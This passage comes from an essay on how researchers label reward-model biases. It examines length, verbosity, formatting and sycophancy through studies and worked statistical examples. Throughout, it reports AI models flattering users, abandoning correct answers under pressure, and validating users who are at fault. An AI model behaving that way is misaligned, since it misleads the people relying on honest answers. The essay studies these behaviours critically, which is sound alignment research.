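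The method is cheap, at roughly $60 to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice, and researchers still use it. Its guarantee holds only if the rewriter's side effects are the same whether it adds or removes the feature, and if their effect on the reward simply adds to the feature's own effect. The second condition would fail if, for instance, the feature was formality and the reward model penalised typos more heavily in formal answers.

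The first assumption is the bigger worry. A rewriter corrects typos in both directions, so that change cancels out. But if it also adds reassurance whenever it lengthens a response and cuts it whenever it shortens one, only the longer version will contain reassurance, however many times it rewrites the text.

Some features also don't apply to some responses. When GPT-4o had to reverse the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes and then reverse it back, it produced a question about folding them so that they are "annoyingly the same size". Reber and colleagues look for such cases by reading the rewrites and acknowledge that judging whether a rewrite is good enough is subjective.

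### Reward models and people on the same pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues used double rewrites to compare reward models with people. For length, list structure and jargon, they took 100 questions from Chatbot Arena. For sycophancy, they generated 100 questions that express an opinion, such as one about whether modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. For vagueness, they used 100 questions, mostly about language processing research, where an unspecific answer is clearly worse. GPT-4o wrote and edited the responses. Three people compared each pair, and the researchers took the majority vote. The raters were online workers for every feature except vagueness, which the researchers rated themselves.

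They then calculated how often four reward models preferred the version with more of the feature, and how often each model's choice differed from the human majority's. On average, the models' choices differed from the majority's on 39.4% of pairs.

This average combines very different results. The reward models preferred the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, while people preferred it in 33.7%. For list structure, the reward models preferred the edited version in 89.5% of pairs, but people usually preferred it too, and the two disagreed on only 12.6% of pairs. "Prefers lists" is therefore an accurate label for these reward models on these questions, but it describes a preference that people share.

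The reward models scored the version with more jargon higher in 47.5% of pairs, while people preferred it in 20.9%. Bharadwaj and colleagues count this as a bias because the gap is large. But a reward model that favours jargon slightly less than half the time isn't encouraging it, at least on this measure, so "penalises jargon less than people do" would be a better label. The difference matters to developers because training on this reward might do little to make a model add jargon.

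The disagreement rates need to be compared with chance. If the reward models and people each chose the response with the feature at their own overall rate, but independently of each other, they would disagree on about 19% of the structure pairs and 49% of the jargon pairs. They actually disagreed on 12.6% of the structure pairs and over 50% of the jargon pairs. So the reward models' choices contain some information about which lists people like, but apparently none about which jargon they will tolerate.

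The human votes are also noisy. Bharadwaj and colleagues report an agreement rate that gives a pair full credit when all three people agree and two-thirds credit when they split two to one. Three people flipping coins would score 75%, or somewhat less if a vote for a tie could count as the dissenting vote. The scores were 71.9% for length and 74.1% for sycophancy, so people seem to have agreed very little about which pairs were better with more length or more sycophancy. Their overall preference rate of 33.7% for length is still informative because it is well below half. The rate of about 50% for sycophancy is harder to interpret. Some people may have liked the sycophantic version and others disliked it, or most may hardly have noticed the difference, because the editing instructions said not to be "over the top".

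### Does the edited feature deserve its name?

Even a perfect edit only shows that whatever the editor changed affects the reward. Reber and colleagues point out that changing the editor's instruction changes which feature is edited. An instruction to make a response "more helpful" could produce warmer advice, while one that also asks for additional relevant information will produce longer answers with more facts. A researcher might report both results under the label "helpfulness".

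Bharadwaj and colleagues used instructions with the same problem. They describe their length feature as verbosity, but they told the editor to make the response longer and change nothing else. Their example edit adds new information, including a recommendation to exercise for at least 30 minutes a day. For sycophancy, they told the editor to validate the user's perspective and mirror their language, so the edit combines at least two features. An increase in reward could come from either.

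The vagueness edits may also have changed the structure of the answers. In the example Bharadwaj and colleagues print, the specific answer is in paragraphs, while the vague one is a list of broad headings with a few words under each. Reward models preferred the vague version in about 61% of pairs, but they also preferred structured responses in 89.5%. If the editor often added headings when making answers vaguer and removed them when making answers more specific, rewriting twice would not cancel the difference in structure. Part of the apparent preference for vagueness could then be a preference for headings.

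To check their labels, Wang and colleagues showed a language model some of their pairs without the label and asked what had changed. Another model judged that most of the first model's descriptions meant essentially the same as the label. This is good evidence that the edits followed the instructions. But a description of how two answers differ will usually mention the most noticeable difference, and the reward may depend on another. A reader shown the two answers about language processing could reasonably say that one is vaguer, even if its score rose because of its headings.

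Varying the two features separately would settle that case. The researcher would write a specific and a vague answer in paragraphs, write both again under headings, and score all four. If the vague answer scores higher in both formats, "vagueness" is a reasonable label. If the answers under headings score higher whether they are vague or specific, headings raise the score, and the label should be "headings".

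## Is a reward for longer answers a reward for verbosity?

Length looks like the easiest feature to label because a computer can count words, but verbosity is harder to establish because it means length that adds no useful content. Suppose a user asks how long to boil an egg for a firm yolk, and one answer is "About ten minutes". A longer answer might pad this by restating the question and wishing the user a good meal. It might instead add that an egg straight from the fridge needs another minute, explain why the yolk sets, or put the steps in a list under a heading. Any of these longer answers could earn a higher reward, but the reason could be padding, more information, more complete reasoning or formatting.

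Annotators may also treat length as a sign of effort when they don't have time to read closely. A reward model trained on their votes could then learn to reward word count itself.

### How length became a suspect

Researchers noticed early on that training on human feedback makes assistants write longer answers, but mostly dismissed this as a side effect of the training algorithm. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the gain in reward came with extra length. They used three preference datasets: WebGPT (long answers to general questions, compared by people), Stack (technical answers ranked by upvotes) and RLCD (conversations with automatically generated preferences). They grouped answers by length into bands 20 tokens wide (a token is a word or piece of a word) and compared rewards before and after training within each band. On WebGPT, the average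 reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 among answers of similar length. So 2% of the gain was independent of length, compared with 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack.

The 2% is less informative than it looks. Training lengthened the average WebGPT answer from 100 tokens to 230, which left few answers from before and after training in the same length band. In a variant that kept the model closer to its starting point, the figure was 15%. The calculation also attributes to length any improvement that comes with longer answers. If training had added one useful 20-token fact to every answer, the calculation would have attributed the whole gain to length.

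Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that depends only on how close an answer is to a target length. On WebGPT, language models simulating annotators preferred the resulting answers to those from before training 56% of the time, compared with 58% for training with the real reward model. Word count alone can't explain these preferences, because a set of longer answers did worse. When the researchers took eight answers from the original model and kept the longest, the average was 141 tokens and the win rate was 48%, while the answers trained for length averaged 118 tokens. The researchers suspect that the penalty for drifting from the starting model discouraged repetition, so the model gained length by becoming more descriptive.

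Length also counted for much more in the reward model's scores than in the annotators' choices. The longer answer won 55.7% of WebGPT comparisons, but the reward model's scores for eight answers to the same prompt correlated .72 with their length. The researchers then dropped comparisons until the longer answer had no advantage in the data. The correlation fell to −.13, but accuracy also fell, from 61.5% to 52.6%, which suggests that the reward model had learned little that was separable from length. On Stack, the same procedure removed the correlation and left accuracy at 61.9%. A model trained with that reward wrote shorter answers than one trained the standard way (148 tokens against 257), and the simulated annotators preferred its answers 57% of the time.

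### Padding and information

If longer answers win because they contain more, adding words without content shouldn't help. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, tested this with GPT-4 as the judge. They divide the quality of an answer into two parts:

quality ∝ desirability + information mass

Desirability covers properties such as correctness and consistency, and doesn't depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer given the prompt. Estimates of it based on conditional entropy grow with word count.

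To add length without information, researchers pasted the same GPT-4 answer three times. The tripled answer won less than half of its comparisons with the original. Answers that GPT-4 had filled with broad, unrelated details also lost to the original. But when the researchers asked for answers that covered all the relevant points thoroughly, those answers beat the originals, which beat concise ones. "Prefers longer answers" therefore seems to be the wrong causal label for this judge.

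However, tripling an answer is such an obvious defect that a judge could penalise it and still reward subtler padding. Entropy also doesn't measure usefulness. Hu and colleagues kept the information mass of the answers with unrelated details close to that of the originals, so under their theory those answers must have lost because of low desirability. The theory is difficult to refute because it can explain any long answer's loss this way. Supporting the label "rewards information" would require a measure of useful content that doesn't depend on which answer won.

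Hu and colleagues also scored concise, original and detailed answers with ten reward models. All ten scored the detailed answers highest and the concise ones lowest. The overall averages were 4.09 for detailed answers, 3.23 for original ones and 1.16 for concise ones. They call this length bias, but their own theory predicts the same ranking from a reward for information. To tell these explanations apart, they would also have needed to score answers padded without adding information.

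People's preferences also depend on what the extra words contain. Human raters in the same study chose the concise answer over GPT-4's original only 10.8% of the time, but raters in the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues chose the longer version in only about a third of the edited pairs. The concise answers came from telling GPT-4 to keep only the most crucial points, which removes content, whereas the edits in the Bharadwaj study were meant to add only length. Calling both results preferences about "length" is an example of the jingle fallacy.

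### Long answers to mathematics problems

A correct solution to a mathematics problem can be made longer and stay correct. Fein and colleagues used GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school mathematics problems. They had a small language model attempt each problem 100 times, then picked one correct and one incorrect solution. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. The same model then expanded the correct solutions to an average of 477 words. Five reward models scored all three solutions, and the researchers recorded how often the original and expanded correct solutions each scored higher than the incorrect one. If length made no difference, the two rates would be equal.

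The table also gives correlations between reward and length from two other tests. One pools responses to many different prompts, and the other compares 64 responses to the same prompt.

| Reward model | Short correct solution wins | Long correct solution wins | Correlation, prompts pooled | Correlation within a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% | +.61 | +.17 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | +.47 | +.09 |
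| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | +.30 | +.07 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | +.37 | −.06 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | +.27 | +.13 |

DeBERTa did no better than chance when the correct solution was short, but usually scored it higher when it was long. The newer models showed the opposite pattern. AllenAI-Llama-8B scored the wrong solution higher on 19% of problems when the correct one was short and on 44% when it was long. All four newer models still scored the long correct solution higher more often than not, so "prefers concise wrong answers" would be an exaggeration. But on a substantial minority of problems, whatever lowered the long solution's score outweighed its being correct. Fein and colleagues suggest that developers overcorrected when they curated the training data to remove a preference for length.

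It is less clear that these models were penalising verbosity. The rewrite instruction asked for more explanation, thorough detail on every step and additional context, which many readers would call completeness. A small model that writes 300 extra words about arithmetic may also make new mistakes, which a good reward model should penalise.

DeBERTa's result is ambiguous too, because the experiment has no long incorrect solution. If DeBERTa also scored long incorrect solutions higher than short correct ones, length would be a good explanation. If it didn't, the extra steps may have helped it distinguish correct reasoning from incorrect reasoning.

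Fein and colleagues next found the direction in each reward model's activations that separates long solutions from short ones, and removed it. After that, the win rate for long correct solutions fell from 83.7% to 46.6% for DeBERTa and rose from 56.2% to 75.5% for AllenAI-Llama-8B. One direction therefore accounts for much of the effect in both models. But they derived it from the same rewrites, so it could represent extra explanation as easily as extra words.

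### Longer than what?

These results show why "length bias" is incomplete as a label. DeBERTa and AllenAI-Llama-8B both have one on these problems, but a developer would have to correct them in opposite directions. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) uses a definition that includes the direction:

length bias = accuracy when the better answer is longer − accuracy when it is shorter

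*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) reports the accuracy of two reward models on a standard benchmark, both when the better answer was longer and when it was shorter. FsfairX scored 95.1% when it was longer and 77.9% when it was shorter, and the difference is a length bias of +17 points. GRM scored 89.9% and 89.3%, a bias of less than 1 point.

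The direction can also depend on which responses the researcher compares. AllenAI-Llama-8B's rewards rise with length when responses to different prompts are pooled, fall slightly with length within a prompt, and drop for the long mathematics solutions. The table's two correlations come from different sets of responses, but Fein and colleagues found a similar gap within a single set, where the average size of the correlation across the five models was .32 with prompts pooled and .10 within prompts. The within-prompt figure is the relevant one, because an incentive concerns responses to the same prompt.

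The effect of added length may also depend on the starting length. Reber and colleagues distinguish the effect of lengthening short responses from that of shortening long ones, and warn that the two can differ substantially. A reward could rise when an answer grows from 50 words to 150 but fall when it grows from 450 to 550. The average over both cases might be close to zero, and it would be misleading to conclude that the reward has no length bias.

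A label also needs a standard of comparison. The reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested favoured longer versions 10 percentage points more often than an indifferent model would, and 26 points more often than people did. A reward model that chose the longer version in 45% of pairs would be biased towards brevity compared with an indifferent model, but towards length compared with people.

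### Lists and bold text

Long answers also tend to contain more formatting. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) compared preferred and rejected answers in several datasets. In votes from Chatbot Arena, preferred answers averaged 192 words and rejected ones 160. Lists appeared in 39% of preferred answers and 32% of rejected ones, and bold text appeared in 7.6% of preferred answers and 4.5% of rejected ones. In a different dataset, where GPT-4 was the judge, 43% of preferred answers and 17% of rejected ones contained bold text. These figures don't show whether the voters and GPT-4 preferred answers for their length, their formatting or something else that good long answers share.

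Zhang and colleagues removed one type of formatting at a time from 200 answers and kept everything else the same. ArmoRM, a reward model, scored the version with bold text higher in 98% of pairs, but the version with lists higher in only 50.5%, which is about chance. For FsfairX, the figures were 95.5% and 68.5%. Bold text adds no words, so length can't explain the higher scores for bold text. But if long answers use more bold text, either model's scores will correlate with word count, and a researcher who looks only at word count could easily choose the wrong label.

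Correcting one of these preferences may leave the other intact or make it worse. OffsetBias-RM is a version of FsfairX retrained to reduce several biases, including length bias. Its preference for bold text was weaker than FsfairX's, at 77.5%, but its preference for lists was stronger, at 84%. Reber and colleagues tested both models by rewriting responses twice, and found that retraining had reduced the effect of length less than a simple comparison suggested and may have introduced a penalty for complexity.

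A reward model can also learn a preference for formatting from very little data. Zhang and colleagues trained one on pairs without lists, and it showed almost no preference for lists (51%). Adding pairs in which the answer with a list won, equal to 0.7% of the dataset, raised that figure to 77.5%. So few pairs could easily go unnoticed in the average formatting rates of a large dataset, so similar rates for preferred and rejected answers don't rule out formatting as the explanation.

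### What controlling for word count removes

Researchers often try to separate length from quality with a regression. The simplest version fits a straight line that predicts reward from length, then subtracts the prediction:

corrected reward = reward − b × length

Subtracting the fitted line leaves a reward that no longer correlates with length in the data used for the fit. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, point out that this is true by construction, so it isn't evidence that the correction worked. They also note that the subtraction removes an association, not a causal effect. Useful content takes words too, so the subtraction may also remove some of the reward for that content.

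Suppose a reward gives 0.5 for each useful fact and ignores padding. Each fact takes 20 words. The number of facts varies between answers with a standard deviation of 2, and the amount of padding varies independently with a standard deviation of 20 words. Length then correlates .89 with the reward, and the regression gives b = 0.02 per word. After the correction, each fact is worth

0.5 − (20 × 0.02) = 0.1

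and 20 words of padding cost 0.4. The correction has removed 80% of the credit for facts and penalised padding that the original reward had ignored. Anyone who took the correlation of .89 as evidence of verbosity would have been wrong.

Adding the number of facts to the regression would solve the problem if raters counted them perfectly. If their counts have a reliability of .5, b falls only from 0.020 to 0.017, so length still looks like an important incentive.

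Shinoda and colleagues' results for existing corrections fit this pattern. They applied locally weighted regression, which fits a curve instead of a straight line, to the reward model FsfairX. On one benchmark, accuracy rose from 49.8% to 80.1% when the better answer was the plainer one, but fell from 88.4% to 59.6% when the better answer was more elaborate. Overall accuracy stayed at 71.3%. The correction replaced a preference for elaborate answers with a weaker preference for plain ones. A simple length penalty did better on another benchmark, where it raised overall accuracy from 86.7% to 89.7%. Such corrections can therefore help when relying on length leads a reward model to prefer the worse answer more often than the better one.

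A correction fitted across prompts may also fail within them. Fein and colleagues found that one such correction cut the average size of the pooled correlation from .32 to .04, but slightly raised the average within prompts, from .10 to .12.

Hu and colleagues criticise a similar adjustment, the length-controlled win rate, which uses regression to estimate how often a model would win if both answers were equally long. The adjusted win rate for concise answers was 35.2%, while human raters preferred them only 10.8% of the time. But the raters were comparing answers of different lengths, which is the difference the adjustment is supposed to remove. When Hu and colleagues had people compare answers of similar length, the concise ones won 29.6% of the time, much closer to the adjusted figure. The adjustment did worse on answers that GPT-4 wrote when asked to be relevant, logical and detailed.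 Their adjusted win rate was 49.4%, compared with 58.9% when people judged answers of similar length, so the adjustment probably removed some credit for content.

### Comparisons that would justify "verbosity"

Choosing between these labels requires several versions of the same answer. For the egg question, a researcher could start with a base answer and write a padded version with 100 extra words of restatement and pleasantries. A fuller version would add 100 words that the user could act on, and a formatted version would put the original words in a list. The labels then make different predictions:

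| Change in reward | "Length" | "Verbosity" | "Completeness" | "Formatting" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From base to padded | Rises | Rises | None | None |
| From base to fuller | Rises | None | Rises | None |
| From padded to fuller | None | Falls | Rises | None |
| From base to formatted | None | None | None | Rises |

If adding padding to an answer raises its reward, that is evidence that the reward doesn't only favour completeness, but it could favour either length or verbosity. The label "verbosity" is justified only if padding raises the reward more than the same number of useful words does. Many rewards will probably increase with both. If 100 words of padding add 0.3 and 100 useful words add 0.8, "favours completeness but also rewards padding" is more accurate than "completeness", "length" or "verbosity" alone.

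Raters should decide which additions are useful before anyone looks at the rewards, because an explanation of why yolks set may help one user but be padding for another. For questions that need reasoning, the fuller version should add a step that the base answer lacks, as well as extra facts. The researcher should also repeat the comparisons with short and long base answers, in case the effect changes direction.

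Annotators should compare the padded and base versions too, some with a tight time limit and some without. If they favour padding only when rushed, they are probably using length as a sign of effort, in which case "verbosity" would misdescribe what they want.

Finally, the set should include correct and incorrect answers at both lengths, which would fill the gap in the mathematics experiment and show how much padding matters relative to correctness. If being correct adds 2.0 to the reward and every 100 words of padding adds 0.3, a wrong answer would need about 670 words of padding to earn the same reward as a correct one. If being correct adds only 0.2, about 70 words would be enough.

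## Does "sycophancy" name one incentive?

Researchers disagree about which behaviour "sycophancy" refers to, whereas those who argue about verbosity at least agree on how to count words. One study uses the word for a model that abandons a correct sum when the user objects, and another uses it for a model that tells a nervous poet her work is wonderful. A reward could encourage both behaviours through one preference or through two separate ones. If there are two, a developer who trains away the caving will still have the flattery.

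### Eight behaviours in 70 papers

Ye and colleagues read 70 papers on AI sycophancy published between 2023 and 2026. They sorted the behaviours in them by whether a response favours the user's position or the user as a person, and whether it does so explicitly or implicitly. They then split positions into factual claims and opinions, and the personal side into traits and emotions, which makes eight kinds of behaviour. The table gives the number of papers that cover each kind, and a paper can count more than once.

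| What the response favours | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| A factual claim | Contradicts a correct answer to side with the user's error (44) | Carries on without correcting the error (11) |
| An opinion | Adopts or endorses it (30) | Picks evidence or framing that suits it (16) |
| The user's abilities or character | Praises them (12) | Lowers standards or defers (1) |
| The user's feelings | Endorses them, warranted or not (11) | Avoids feedback that might upset (5) |

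Most of what researchers know about "sycophancy" concerns models that give in on factual questions, and almost nobody has studied models that lower their standards without saying so.

The 106 experts in the survey recognised some of these behaviours as sycophancy much more readily than others. On a scale from −3 to +3, dropping a correct answer after the user objects averaged 2.13, and unwarranted praise averaged 1.74. Selecting information to support the user's opinion, an implicit behaviour, scored about the same as praise (1.75). But implicit behaviour directed at the person averaged only 0.14. Leaving out feedback that could hurt the user's feelings averaged 0.39, and deferential language 0.21. Individual experts agreed poorly with one another, so these averages describe the field rather than a typical researcher.

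Ye and colleagues conclude that experts count person-directed behaviour as sycophantic only when it is explicit, but the wording of the items suggests that the experts may have been reacting to whether an item mentions a fault. The explicit items that scored high do mention one, either that the praise is "unwarranted" or that the model affirms feelings "regardless of whether doing so is appropriate" (1.40). Several of the implicit items mention none, such as mirroring the user's communication style (−0.27) or having a generally positive tone (−0.64). One explicit item without a fault, expressing excitement about talking to the user, scored −0.16. If the experts were reacting to the fault, they were using something close to the definition of sycophancy as *inappropriate* agreement, and a label based on counting warm or agreeable phrases would not match what they mean by the word.

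### Two benchmarks with opposite rankings

If sycophancy were one attribute of a model, different tests of it should rank models in roughly the same order. Two well-known tests give opposite results for Google's Gemini. *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) found Gemini the most sycophantic of three models, while *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found it the least sycophantic of eleven.

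SycEval measures how often models change their answers to mathematics problems and medical questions when a user disputes them, either after the model has answered or pre-emptively. Gemini changed its answer in 62.5% of cases and ChatGPT in 56.7%, with Claude in between.

ELEPHANT mostly uses requests for personal advice, where there is often no correct answer. Cheng and colleagues start from the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of "face", the image of themselves that people want to keep up in front of others, and define social sycophancy as preserving the user's face too much. A judge model, GPT-4o, reads each response and decides whether it validates the user's feelings, whether it is indirect (vague suggestions where clear guidance was possible), and whether it accepts the way the user has framed the problem. For each behaviour,

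score = share of the model's responses that show it − share of human responses that show it

On 3,027 general advice queries, the models validated the user in 72% of their responses, while people did so in 22% of theirs. Cheng and colleagues also used 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole", where people describe a conflict and other users vote on who was at fault. In these posts, the voters had blamed the poster.

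A fourth measure, moral sycophancy, uses conflicts in which the voters found the poster not at fault. GPT-4o rewrote each story from the other party's side, and each model then judged whether the narrator was at fault in both versions. The score is the share of pairs in which the model found neither narrator at fault. The average was 48%, and Gemini scored 15%.

Ye and colleagues argue that the rankings conflict because the benchmarks measure different behaviours. Developers now train models to keep a correct answer under pressure, but that training need not make them less soothing when a user asks about their marriage. This account of the tests seems right, but the reversal is weaker evidence than it sounds, for three reasons.

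SycEval tested Gemini 1.5 Pro, while ELEPHANT tested the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash. Only three model families appear in both studies, so even if the two tests were unrelated, the families' order would be exactly reversed by chance one time in six.

Most of what SycEval counts is hard to call sycophancy. The model changed a wrong answer to a right one in 43.5% of cases, which Fanous and colleagues call progressive sycophancy, and a right answer to a wrong one in only 14.7%. Three quarters of the total therefore consists of models accepting a valid correction, which Ye and colleagues' experts rated almost exactly neutral (−0.14). A model that makes more mistakes at first has more to correct, so Gemini may have scored highest partly because it was worse at mathematics or medicine. A better measure would be the share of initially right answers that the model changed to wrong ones.

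Gemini may also have scored low on ELEPHANT simply because it was harsh. An earlier version of the benchmark, in *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), also included posts whose authors the voters had cleared. Gemini blamed 47% of those authors, and GPT-4o blamed 5%. A model that blamed everyone would score zero for moral sycophancy, the best possible score, because it would never clear both narrators.

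### Disagreement inside one benchmark

ELEPHANT's scores don't agree very well with each other either. It measured the same three behaviours on its two main sets of posts, general advice queries and posts by people at fault, which allows a small multitrait-multimethod comparison. Calculated from the published scores for the eleven models, the correlation between the two sets is .85 for indirectness and .62 for accepting the user's framing, but −.14 for validation. Qwen validated users less than any other model on general queries, and more than any except GPT-4o when the user was at fault. Indirectness and framing, which ELEPHANT treats as separate behaviours, correlate at .93 on the general queries.

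Eleven models are too few to take these numbers literally. Without Qwen and Gemini, the figure for validation would be about +.5. But the result suggests that "validates the user" may need splitting into comforting people in general and comforting people who are in the wrong. How sycophantic a model appears can also depend heavily on which behaviour is measured. OpenAI said it had trained GPT-5 to be less sycophantic, and GPT-5 was the most direct of the eleven on general advice. But it was also the most likely to accept doubtful assumptions in statements such as "I think my partner doesn't care about me".

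A model's measured sycophancy also depends partly on how the model is accessed. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) applies ELEPHANT's tests to the same models through both the chat interface that ordinary users see and the programming interface that researchers normally use, and reports that the scores differ.

Cheng and colleagues rewrote the prompts in the third person to try to reduce sycophancy, and their results also provide a better check on what these scores mean. If a model is protecting the user's face, it should stop when the user is removed from the story. The validation results largely fit this prediction, with GPT-4o's score on posts by people at fault falling from .76 to .32. But GPT-4o still cleared both narrators in 35% of the moral conflicts, compared with 40% before, and Llama-70B did so in 68%, compared with 67% before.

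Models that clear both sides just as often when neither side is the user are probably not doing it to please the user. Each version of the story presents only one party's case, which a reader may reasonably find convincing. The models may instead have guessed that the person in the story was the user, and some did reply with "you" to third-person prompts on general advice. Still, "believes whoever tells the story" fits these results at least as well as "moral sycophancy" does, and the two would need different fixes.

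### Three factors and a common one

Rehani and colleagues developed a questionnaire to measure how readers perceive sycophancy. They started with 30 statements covering nine possible facets, including hedging, deference to authority and insincerity. They kept eight statements, which fall into three groups, or factors. A statement's loading measures how strongly it reflects its factor and is usually no higher than 1.

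| Statement about the chatbot | Factor | Loading, second sample | Loading, third sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported the user's viewpoint | Uncritical agreement | .82 | .75 |
| Disagreed with the user's points (reversed) | Uncritical agreement | .93 | .87 |
| Questioned the user's assumptions (reversed) | Uncritical agreement | .69 | .71 |
| Showed excessive flattery | Obsequiousness | .74 | .76 |
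| Appeared eager to please | Obsequiousness | .72 | .89 |
| Prioritised getting in the user's good graces | Obsequiousness | .88 | .77 |
| Was enthusiastic about the conversation | Excitement | .73 | .57 |
| Appeared excited to engage | Excitement | .92 | .85 |

The three factors correlate with each other at .27 to .62 in the second sample and .44 to .58 in the third. A one-factor model fitted the third sample's ratings significantly worse, which suggests that sycophancy has distinguishable parts. But the researchers also found evidence for a general factor behind all three, which they estimate accounts for 70% of the variance in total scores in the second sample and 61% in the third.

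Part of that core probably comes from the conversations the researchers chose. The chatbots' instructions turned agreement and flattery up or down together, which would create a correlation between them even if the two were otherwise unrelated. The published averages and standard deviations allow a rough estimate of this effect. In the second sample, uncritical agreement and obsequiousness correlate at .61, and the instructions alone would produce about .50. Among chatbots with the same instructions, the correlation is only about .22 in the second sample and .27 in the third. These correlations are real but modest, and they would probably be somewhat higher if the ratings contained no error. A general factor calculated from ordinary responses might account for much less than 61 or 70%.

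The facets of sycophancy also correlate differently with empathy and trust. People who saw more sycophancy overall also saw more empathy (correlations of .32 and .24), which could mean that warmth makes a chatbot sycophantic or that people find it hard to tell the two apart. But empathy correlates .34 with uncritical agreement and .45 with excitement in both samples, and hardly at all with obsequiousness (.09 and −.06). Trust correlates negatively with obsequiousness (−.26 and −.34) and positively with excitement (.24 and .25), so the two partly cancel out in the total score. A developer who saw only that total might conclude that sycophancy is almost unrelated to trust.

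Of the three facets, excitement seems to fit the name "sycophancy" least well. The instructions to flatter and agree raised it much less than the other two, and the experts had rated expressions of excitement as slightly non-sycophantic. The scale also omits hedging, because the hedging statements were dropped during selection, whereas ELEPHANT counts indirectness as a main form of sycophancy. Two teams could therefore both report a rise in "social sycophancy" when the behaviours they measured share only a general friendliness towards the user.

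### Separate parts inside a model

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) looked for the parts of sycophancy in language models' internal activations. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, they separate agreement with a user's incorrect claim from praise unrelated to correctness, and compare both with agreement when the user is right. For each behaviour, they calculated a direction by taking a model's average activations over examples with the behaviour and subtracting the average over examples without it. They then steered the model by adding or subtracting that direction as it wrote. The directions for agreement and praise differed, and steering could change one behaviour without the other. Ye and colleagues cite this as evidence that their categories reflect separate processes. Vennemeyer is a co-author of Ye and colleagues' taxonomy, so the two papers are not fully independent. The experiments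 also used controlled factual tasks, in which agreement and praise are easier to tell apart than in a personal conversation, such as one about a divorce.

Experiments on people support the same conclusion. Ye and colleagues describe a study of 3,285 participants by Rathje and colleagues that varied a chatbot's validating language separately from its one-sided choice of facts. The validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable, while the one-sided facts mainly made people's attitudes more extreme.

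Sycophantic behaviours can share a factor and still be separable. Pupils who read well also tend to spell well, and a good school improves both, but a teacher can drill spelling without changing anyone's reading. Factor analysis describes which behaviours occur together across a set of conversations, while steering shows what happens when somebody changes one of them. If training on human feedback has raised both agreement and praise, they will occur together in finished models even though different internal directions control them.

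For a reward label, the separable parts matter more, because an incentive is defined by how the reward changes when one feature changes and the others stay fixed. Suppose a reward adds 1.0 for each unit of agreement and subtracts 0.4 for each unit of praise, and the two features, each with a standard deviation of 1, correlate .6 across responses. Praise will still correlate about +.24 with the reward. A sycophancy score that averages the two features will correlate strongly with the reward, so a developer may report that the reward encourages flattery even though it penalises praise.

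### What annotators seem to have rewarded

Cheng and colleagues also applied their judge to preference data. Among responses to 1,445 advice queries from three datasets, 38% of the preferred responses validated the user, compared with 33% of the rejected ones. Indirectness was also more common in preferred responses (58% against 54%). The rate of accepting the user's framing did not differ significantly between the two groups. They found the same pattern in HH-RLHF, with 5% against 4% for validation, 47% against 41% for indirectness, and 55% on both sides for framing.

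They summarise this by saying that preference datasets reward social sycophancy, but one of the three behaviours had no advantage and the other two had only small ones. The comparison also doesn't control for length or any other feature. The result for indirectness needs particular care because Movva and colleagues found that HH-RLHF responses win less often when they express uncertainty or deflect the question. Both findings could be true if annotators like tentative suggestions but dislike evasion, in which case the same annotators could be described as rewarding hedging or as penalising it.

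Sharma and colleagues had earlier tried to hold other features fixed. They asked GPT-4 to compare the two responses in each of 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF on 23 features, such as how truthful, well written and authoritative they were. One feature was whether a response matched the user's beliefs, biases and preferences. They then fitted a Bayesian logistic regression to predict the annotators' choices from all 23 comparisons at once. It correctly predicted about 71% of held-out choices, and matching the user's views was among the strongest predictors.

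The regression is better evidence than a raw win rate because it estimates separate effects for truthfulness and style. It supports "rewards agreement" more clearly than "rewards sycophancy", since a response also matches the user's beliefs when those beliefs are correct. The truthfulness feature should in principle account for any preference for correct agreement, but GPT-4's truthfulness ratings will have contained some errors, so the regression could attribute part of that preference to matching the user's beliefs.

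### Why removing one direction didn't work

Fein and colleagues applied to other biases the correction that they had used on length. They found each direction by the same subtraction of averages that Vennemeyer and colleagues used, and scaled it to a length of 1. They then took the component along that direction, p, out of every activation h:

corrected h = h − (p · h) p

The procedure also reduced biases related to expressed uncertainty and answer position, but not sycophancy. Fein and colleagues therefore classify sycophancy as a "high-complexity" bias. They suggest that the features involved are correlated with signs of quality and with each other, so that a correction along a single direction tends to redirect the bias instead of removing it.

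The invented reward above shows how that could happen. Suppose agreement and praise have separate, perpendicular directions in the reward model, worth +1.0 and −0.4, and a researcher builds her "sycophancy" direction from examples that contain equal amounts of both. Her direction lies halfway between the two. If she removes it to eliminate the incentive for sycophancy, agreement is still worth +0.7, and the penalty for praise grows from −0.4 to −0.7.

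A single incentive could also resist correction. A reward for "agreeing with an error" applies only when the response agrees with the user and the user is wrong. Removing a general direction for agreement would also remove the reward for confirming what the user got right. If the examples used to find the direction all involve users who are wrong, the direction will mix agreement with falsehood, and removing it may make the reward model less sensitive to truth. The failed correction therefore shows that sycophancy isn't simple in these models, but it doesn't show that sycophancy has several parts.

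A narrower behaviour may be easier to target. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), included in Ye and colleagues' review, considered only whether a model gives more positive feedback on a poem when the user says they like it. They trained a linear probe on a reward model's activations and reduced the reward by a penalty based on the probe's output. Selecting the best of N responses with this adjusted reward produced less of the behaviour. This doesn't conflict with the result from deleting a direction, because penalising a probe's output is a different operation. But both results would be expected if "feedback that follows the user's taste" is a more natural unit inside a reward model than "sycophancy".

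### When the coefficient has the wrong sign

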